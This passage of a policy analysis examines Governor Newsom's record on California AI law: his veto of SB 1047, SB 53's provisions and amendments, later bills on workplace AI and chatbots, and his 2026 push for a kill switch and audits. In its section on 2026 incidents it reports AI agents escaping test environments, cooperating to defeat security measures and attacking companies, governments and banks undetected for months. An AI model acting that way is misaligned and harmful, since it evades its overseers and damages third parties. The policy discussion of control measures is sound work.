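SB 53 penalises companies for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks, but not for causing deaths. A company that followed its framework and reported a disaster on time would owe no penalty under SB 53, although victims could still sue under existing law. The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum penalty by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life, which makes the law sound stricter than it is.

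SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrower group than SB 1047 would have protected. The law protects these employees when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. A later article in the San Francisco Public Press reported that they could usually speak up only after harm had occurred, but the statute does not set that limit.

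### The two bills and the veto message

The table sets SB 1047 and SB 53 beside what Newsom wrote in his veto message.

| Provision | SB 1047 | Veto message | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Smaller, specialised models may be as dangerous | General-purpose models over 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | No test | Not mentioned | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
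| How people use the model | No effect on duties | Should matter | Developers publish intended uses; no effect on duties |
| Keeping up to date | State agency could change the compute threshold | Rules must "keep pace" with the technology | State agency recommends changes; legislature must pass them |
| Safety protocol | Required, with reasonable care | "Must be adopted" | Required, but the company sets the standard |
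| Kill switch | Required | Not mentioned | None |
| Release of dangerous models | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Not mentioned | No bar |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not mentioned | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Not mentioned | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Not mentioned | Employees with safety roles |
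| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Severe consequences for "bad actors" | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could sue for damages | Not mentioned | None beyond existing law |
| CalCompute | Planned | Not mentioned | Planned |

SB 53 still uses a compute threshold and still doesn't consider how a model is used, both of which Newsom criticised in his veto message on SB 1047. He didn't criticise most of the provisions that SB 53 leaves out in that message.

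### The models it still misses

Newsom warned about "smaller, specialized models". SB 53 excludes small models because they fall below its compute threshold, and a specialised model may not count as a foundation model even if it is large. SB 1047 would have covered a specialised model that met its compute and cost thresholds. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic code, used roughly a forty-fifth of the compute needed to be covered by either bill.

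Legislators acknowledged the gap in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They thus accepted Newsom's prediction but left the response to a later law. Newsom signed the bill, although he had called such a gap a source of false security in 2024.

The revenue test narrows the law further. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold little could train one of the world's most powerful models without publishing a safety framework. The test protects small businesses, one aim of those who thanked Newsom for the veto, but it does nothing about dangerous models from small developers.

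SB 53 fixes one flaw in SB 1047's thresholds. It sets no minimum training cost, so a model stays covered even if cheaper chips lower the cost of training it. Even a small developer must publish basic facts and report incidents if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 still uses training compute to define the models it covers, so more efficient training methods remain a problem. Like SB 1047's definition, SB 53's leaves out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. It can suggest replacing compute with a different measure, which SB 1047's regulators could not have adopted, but it cannot change the definitions itself. Newsom had written that "adaptability is critical", yet SB 1047 would have let regulators lower the compute threshold without a new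 law.

### How the experts' report became a bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In May, the Senate voted 37 to 0 for an early version, which was mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July, after the experts published their final report, Wiener added the safety and disclosure rules, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which the new bill's sponsors traced its provisions on published protocols, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections to four recommendations in the experts' report. The sponsors acknowledged that the experts had not endorsed any specific bill.

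Wiener did not bring back SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its bar on release or its liability for harm. Opponents disliked these provisions most, and the experts' report made no recommendation on them, so it gave him no support for reviving them. In July he agreed to make companies disclose whether they could shut down models they controlled, but the final law does not include that requirement.

He also agreed to annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared letting developers audit themselves to letting students grade their own exams. The outside audits followed the experts' "trust but verify" approach more closely than the earlier draft had.

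The committee used the report less convincingly on thresholds. It quoted the experts' doubts about compute and responded by adding a revenue test. The revenue threshold was then $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal. But a developer had to meet both the compute and revenue tests, so the change could only reduce the number covered. The experts had also warned against relying on ordinary measures of company size.

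One feature of the July draft came much closer to answering Newsom's objection. Once a developer had trained a single model above 10^26 operations, the draft required its safety protocol to address its other foundation models too. The developer could exclude a model that posed no material catastrophic risk, but had to explain how it decided. Under this draft, if Anthropic had trained one model above the threshold, it would also have had to account for its Claude models below it.

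The same draft contained the only justification for the number itself, a proposed finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier of foundation model development". The final law kept the number without that finding.

### What came out, and who wanted it out

Legislators weakened the bill in two rounds, at the end of August and on 5 September. In a second analysis with the same title, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had:

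- removed the audits;
- raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million;
- excluded large developers' models below the compute threshold;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered with the Department of Technology's recommendations;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
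- limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

The third change matters most for judging Newsom's sincerity, because the bill had covered some smaller models and this change removed them. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for it. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had asked for particular edits.

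Newsom's office therefore had a chance to defend the coverage of smaller models. No public record shows whether it tried to, or whether it asked for the change, but Newsom signed the resulting bill. In the signing announcement, Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". He had complained of not getting that sort of help on SB 1047.

The companies took different positions. Anthropic gave Wiener's team technical assistance and on 8 September became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *It's Round 2 in California* that SB 53 required companies to disclose their plans and tests and to "tell the truth about them".

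On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* interpreted this as a request to ignore California's rules in favour of looser ones. The final law grants a small part of the request. It lets companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard, but only if the Office of Emergency Services has found that standard at least roughly as strict.

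Google took no public position. Meta launched a political committee to resist state regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed another.

Several trade groups were still listed as opponents on 9 September, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, whose representatives had held talks with Wiener. Some had asked for amendments rather than the bill's defeat, and the committee noted that they might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

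Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objected in a letter about an earlier draft of SB 53 that a threshold based on the cost of compute could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous smaller ones. It wanted lawmakers to consider a model's capabilities, setting and specific uses instead. Newsom had made nearly the same arguments when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he still signed SB 53.

The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Earlier that month, Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto of SB 1047 before a stint at the White House, told Transformer he was about 75 per cent confident the bill would become law.

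### What Newsom said when he signed

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom gave no reason for keeping the compute threshold. He did not mention 10^26 operations, the revenue test, smaller models or SB 1047. He called the experts' report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI. He wrote that SB 53 built on that report and would give people more confidence in how companies developed their models.

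Two of the six paragraphs in Newsom's SB 53 signing message are about the federal government. If Congress adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted California to align its law with them so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting rules. This was consistent with his SB 1047 veto message, in which he accepted state action partly because Congress might not act.

A governor doesn't have to give reasons for signing a bill, so the omission alone would mean little. But Newsom asked for changes when he signed SB 253, Wiener's climate disclosure bill. He could have done the same with SB 53 by asking for a follow-up bill on smaller models.

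The California Governor's Office's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), came closer to an explanation. It called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" and presented the yearly review of definitions as a way to keep the law current. It also repeated the veto message's count of leading AI companies in California, this time as evidence that regulation and growth could go together.

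Li, Cuéllar and Chayes gave the law a measured endorsement in the same release, writing that it "moves us towards" transparency and "trust but verify". The law makes companies disclose more, but without audits the state has few ways to check what they disclose. Transformer concluded that catching a company that broke its own promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

### How the three readings fare

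SB 53's compute trigger counts against the policy reading, which predicted a law based on use or tested ability, with compute at most a first filter. The best reply is that SB 53 uses compute only as a first filter, to identify the developers that must disclose something. Large developers must then explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about the results. The experts had accepted compute for that purpose, and the duties it triggers are light, as Heim and Koessler had advised. A sincere critic of SB 1047 could therefore sign SB 53 without changing his mind.

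That reply explains the compute threshold but not the revenue test, which went against the experts' advice, or the removal of large developers' smaller models from coverage. It also implies that Newsom objected to a size threshold mainly when it brought heavy duties. That would be a legitimate reason for the veto, but not the one he put first. If the danger of smaller models had been decisive, SB 53 should have troubled him at least as much, because it does not cover them and requires less of everyone else.

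If industry pressure drove the veto, Newsom would be expected to sign a later bill with a trigger that leading companies would accept, and SB 53 fits that prediction well. Legislators had cut the bill to satisfy opponents, one leading developer had endorsed it, and most of the others already published something like the required documents. When Newsom signed it, KQED's headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. On this view, he could take credit for a safety law without giving the industry much reason to punish him.

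But not all of the industry had accepted SB 53. Trade groups still opposed it, OpenAI had asked for a broader exemption, and some of the richest investors and companies were funding a campaign against state regulation. A governor who only wanted to please them could have vetoed this bill too. However, a second veto would also have hurt him politically, because he had commissioned the report the bill was based on, and Transformer cited polling showing that most of his Democratic constituents did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves.

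Newsom's signature alone is weak evidence for either reading. Suppose he had a 90 per cent chance of signing such a mild bill if the policy reading is right, and a 75 per cent chance if the pressure reading is right. Someone who had thought the two readings equally likely would then favour the policy reading by only six to five. The amendments and the missing explanation for the threshold are stronger evidence, and they support the pressure reading, or at least a policy reading in which his main concern was the burden on developers.

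On the persuasion reading, Newsom would be expected to follow advisers he trusted. Li attacked SB 1047 before he vetoed it, then helped write the report and endorsed SB 53 before any objection Newsom might have had to it became public. He followed the experts' advice on disclosure, incident reports and, in part, whistleblowers. He did not insist on the outside scrutiny they considered essential, which the industry had more reason to resist. If he was persuaded, both the experts and the companies seem to have influenced him.

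## What do his other AI decisions since the veto show?

Newsom's later decisions fit his stated reasons better than SB 53 does, although politics could explain most of them too. In 2025 he vetoed several bills on particular uses of AI, the kind of rule he had seemed to favour in his SB 1047 veto message, but in 2026 he signed laws on most of the same subjects. In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations' computers, he began to pursue the kill switch and outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

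### The uses he declined to regulate in 2025

California's legislators considered 48 AI bills in 2025. Newsom signed eight and vetoed three, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). The vetoes test his 2024 veto message better than the signings do, because he rejected rules for some of the settings he had said SB 1047 failed to address.

SB 7 dealt with automated decision systems at work. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), these systems typically produce scores, classifications or recommendations that assist or replace managers' judgement. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using such a system for decisions about their employment. It would also have barred employers from relying on the system alone to discipline or dismiss anyone, and let workers request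 the data it used.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his message, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main source of data, because ratings can help employers reward good work. On dismissals, he wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked before adding a new law.

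The complaint about innocuous tools is almost the same as his 2024 complaint that SB 1047 set strict standards for "even the most basic functions". He had now made it about a rule for employers as well as one for AI developers, which suggests that he meant it. But SB 7 also covered the critical decisions he had said SB 1047 overlooked, and most workplace software is far smaller than a frontier model. If he had mainly wanted to regulate small systems in high-risk settings, he would probably have asked for changes to SB 7 before it reached him.

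### The children's chatbot bill

He vetoed AB 1064 the same day. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship, to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, giving unsupervised therapy or having sexual conversations. Lawsuits had blamed chatbots for the suicides of two boys aged 14 and 16.

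Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared that the restrictions were broad enough to "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of conversational AI (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely.

The technology industry had made the same argument. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told legislators that the bill "effectively BANS access" to general-purpose AI for anyone under 18. On 19 September, the coalition acknowledged in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) that amendments had improved the bill, but still asked Newsom to reject it. He then wrote that he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban" the technology.

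The argument has some merit. A chatbot can produce almost any text, so a company could hardly prove that its product would never encourage an eating disorder, and excluding children might have been the safest way to comply. But the bill covered only chatbots that remembered personal information, asked unprompted questions about emotions and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could apparently have avoided the restrictions by removing one of those features from the version it gave children.

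The lobbying was also public and expensive. TechNet, a trade group, ran social media ads urging people to ask for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). The bill's sponsor blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The sponsor was not neutral, but Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* also concluded that Newsom had largely taken the industry's side.

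Newsom did sign a milder bill, SB 243. It requires chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report on those procedures to the state's health department. The companies must also tell children they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. Newsom promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

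### Two more requests for proof

Newsom gave similar reasons for rejecting two other bills that day. SB 11 would have required tools that create digital replicas of people to link to a warning about legal liability. He thought it was unclear whether a warning would deter anyone from impersonating others. SB 771 would have made social media platforms liable when their algorithms relayed content that violated civil rights laws. Newsom called it "premature" because he thought the state should first find out whether existing laws were adequate.

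None of these bills regulated frontier models, so the demand for evidence in his SB 1047 message was closer to a habit than an excuse invented for that bill. That makes it more believable as a reflection of how he thinks about new rules, but less useful for predicting what would satisfy him.

### What he signed a year later

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, the successor to SB 7. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision and the employer must notify the worker. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a legal summary written before he signed, gave 1 July 2027 as the starting date.

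The new law largely addressed his complaint about innocuous tools. SB 7 had required notice before an employer started using a system, whereas SB 947 requires it only for a decision to discipline or dismiss someone. A business that uses software only to arrange shifts would therefore not have to send a notice. Workers can still ask for the data behind a decision, according to the California State Senate's *In The News*.

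His other condition for a new law was that he first assess the privacy agency's rules. This was harder to meet because he signed SB 947 less than a year after calling those rules "forthcoming". He had made a similar reversal on pharmacy benefit managers.

SB 947 was contested. The California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's source, and the Senate passed it by 29 votes to 9. Republicans Kelly Seyarto and Megan Dahle voted against it in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Because the costs fall on employers across the economy, Newsom's decision to sign it shows more willingness to burden business than his signing of SB 53 did, though not to burden AI developers in particular.

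He signed several other laws on particular uses of AI that day, which his office described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026):

- Employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and they face new limits on workplace surveillance, including tools that try to recognise workers' emotions.
- Doctors and other licensed staff can use their own judgement when AI is part of a patient's care.
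- Developers of clinical decision tools must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias.
- New civil and criminal provisions protect people's likenesses and punish false impersonation, the main subject of the vetoed SB 11.

The rule for clinical tools most closely matches what Newsom seemed to want in 2024. It puts a duty on developers based on what their product does, so it can cover a small company's diagnostic software as easily as a large one's. The law on gene synthesis, AB 1864, is also relevant to his warning about small, specialised models. It requires companies that make genetic material to check their customers and their orders. Someone who designed a virus with a small biological model could have trouble obtaining the DNA, even though neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have covered the model.

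On 10 September, Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology, and the laws California enacted that month included restrictions on chatbots. He had returned to the subject within a year of vetoing AB 1064, as he promised when he vetoed it.

Other new laws protected jobs directly. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes one that stops California State University from replacing its teachers with AI and another that requires public school employees to be human. Annette Bernhardt, who directs a programme on technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that employers had previously faced "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and management by algorithm.

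### The unions' price

Labour leaders had given Newsom a political reason to sign AI bills. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they told him his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign, and that he signed seven. That September he also visited South Carolina, which will hold the first Democratic primary of 2028.

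This makes the worker laws weaker evidence for the policy reading, but they still support it. Newsom put his objections to SB 7 in writing in October 2025, months before the unions made their demand, and SB 947 met the most specific of them. He may have signed SB 947 for political reasons, but his earlier objections help explain how it differed from SB 7.

The two union bills he vetoed would have protected healthcare workers. Medical care is as clear a high-risk setting as any, so if policy explains his decisions, those bills must have had particular faults. But a governor who wanted only the unions' endorsement would also have had little reason to veto them. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, was pleased overall but said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare.

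Newsom also used the signings to attack President Trump. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House the day before and announced a "morally binding" agreement on safety. Newsom issued an executive order declaring that in California artificial intelligence would be called "Artificial Intelligence", and joked that superintelligence was not coming from the White House. The signing date is weak evidence of Newsom's motives, because 30 September was his last day to act on the session's bills.

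### The incidents of 2026

By then Newsom had changed his approach to frontier models. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies. The targets also included governments and banks. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, Newsom wrote that some agents had worked together to defeat security measures and that some attacks had gone undetected for months. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

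Some of the alarm came from inside the industry. Early in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed his call. Trump dismissed the calls as a "conspiracy".

### From voluntary checks to a kill switch

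Newsom had already signed two laws on outside assessment that month. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. But frontier developers would not yet have to give these assessors access.

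The executive order, signed on 18 September, took up that omission. It told the Government Operations Agency to publish its requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to start carrying out the auditor law by 1 December 2027. It also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on four possible changes to state law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organisations on site for regular audits and tests;
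- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works;
- widening incident reports to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

Newsom asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of these measures, so in principle his advisers could have rejected them. But his office was already promoting a kill switch when it named the advisers five days later. The full headline of the announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), included the phrase "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'".

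The four experts were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House Chief Digital Officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor. Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance Newsom had praised in his veto message. The group had less than eight weeks to help answer the order's questions, whereas the experts Newsom appointed in 2024 took almost nine months.

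Kuang described the order as a "change of tune" and noted that it revived parts of the vetoed bill. In the order, Newsom recounted his earlier work on AI, including the 2024 expert group and SB 53, but left out the veto that had led him to appoint the group. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he now thinks the veto was a mistake.

### What the November report proposed

The administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report, on 18 November. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, describes the report's recommendations. The table compares the main ones with the bill Newsom vetoed and the law he signed in 2025.

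| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement | Developers show that they can do so; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None | Licensed organisations test models during training, development and deployment |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, as judged by courts | Set by each developer | Set by the state |
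| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees with safety roles | Adds contractors and former employees to SB 53's protections |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it; the state can limit it |
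| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Funded by a surcharge on what developers pay auditors |

On most of these subjects, the report goes further than SB 1047. It would let state officials order a shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain its system, while SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a dangerous model. SB 1047 also had no limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. The recommendations described by the governor's office do not include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the new state standards could have the same effect.

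The report also addresses a problem SB 1047's audits would have faced. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose and hire them. Under its proposals, the state could also revoke an auditor's licence for lacking independence or expertise.

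### Whom would the rules cover?

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, so it matters which models the new proposals would cover. The order used SB 53's terms, "large frontier developers" for the on-site audits and "frontier models" for the kill switch. If those terms keep their legal meanings, the kill switch would have the same gap as SB 53 and would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

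Newsom's language in November was much broader. He announced "baseline standards for all AI developers" and wrote that the state should set standards for "all AI companies". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) described their reach in the same way. Taken literally, these standards would cover the small developers whose exemption Newsom had criticised in 2024 and accepted in 2025. They would also put new costs on the start-ups that many opponents of SB 1047 had wanted to protect.

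But the slogan in the press release is not a legal definition, and some of the rules would still depend on size. CalMatters reported that the duty to demonstrate a shutdown would fall on "developers of large AI systems". The most likely arrangement is a minimum standard for everyone and stricter duties for the largest developers. That would address Newsom's first objection better than SB 53 does, if the minimum standard imposes substantial duties on a small company with a dangerous model.

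His later decisions are less consistent with his second objection, that SB 1047 regulated development without regard to use. Tests during training and limits on AI that designs AI also regulate development, because they apply before anyone uses a model to answer customers or diagnose patients. By November 2026 he was supporting strict rules for frontier models alongside separate rules for employers, doctors and chatbots.

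### The decision passes to Becerra

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether any of this becomes law. Becerra, also a Democrat, called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". That list did not include limits on recursive self-improvement. He supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

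Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another executive order the following week. Under the order, state agencies would begin preparing to carry out bills that legislators had drafted but not passed. Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drawn on the report. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

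An order like that can save agencies time, but it cannot impose new duties on developers unless a law authorizes them, and Becerra could withdraw it. Newsom said legislators should ideally act in a special session, because the laws could then take effect immediately. He had raised the possibility of a special session in September. Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to call it, because a new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. When someone asked whether Newsom was trying to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was doing his job.

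### Which readings does the change fit?

The policy reading can easily explain the change. In 2024 Newsom had asked for evidence of what AI systems could do, and by September 2026 agents were attacking real organisations. He then proposed stricter rules without waiting for mass casualties, in keeping with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. The kill switch and audits don't contradict any specific criticism in his veto message, which mentioned neither.

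But if Newsom objected to a kill switch or audits in 2024, he left an important reason out of his veto message. Otherwise, he had less reason to veto SB 1047, which contained them, or to sign SB 53 after legislators had taken the audits out. His best defence is that his demand for evidence applied to SB 1047 as a whole, so he did not need to criticise each part.

Newsom had responded less strongly to earlier evidence. He signed SB 53 without an audit requirement, even though companies had warned about biological weapons in 2025 and his own experts had advised outside scrutiny. A real attack is stronger evidence than a test result, so his reaction in 2026 may have been reasonable. But the attacks also frightened voters in a way that the companies' test reports had not.

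This is the best evidence for the view that Newsom was responding to pressure. Strict AI rules had become popular, and they gave Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, a way to contrast himself with Trump. He presented the November recommendations in Washington and urged Congress to adopt them as a national minimum. Strict rules had also become easier to support. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation in a statement by Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead Newsom's 2024 expert group.

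Recommending a policy also commits a governor to less than signing a law. The frontier bills Newsom signed in 2026 set up verifiers and auditors without requiring developers to use them, and the measures that would impose the heaviest burdens are waiting for another governor's signature. The most informative test would have been a strict frontier bill that the leading developers oppose. He has not yet had to sign or veto one, and he will probably leave office without having to.

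Newsom's own account somewhat supports the persuasion reading. His reasons for the order included calls from "some within the AI industry, including company leaders" for a slower pace and stricter regulation. In 2024 most of the large developers had warned him that SB 1047 would do harm, and those warnings seem to have persuaded him. When prominent developers began to ask for restraint, he shifted toward it too. But their support also made it politically safer to act, so his shift fits the pressure reading almost as well.

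The attacks, the public alarm, the approaching campaign and the developers' shift in position all came within a few months, and any of them could have changed Newsom's position. Their effects may be easier to separate once he leaves office. If models keep escaping from tests but voters lose interest in AI safety and the companies turn against strict rules, it would be hard to attribute his continued support for a kill switch to pressure.
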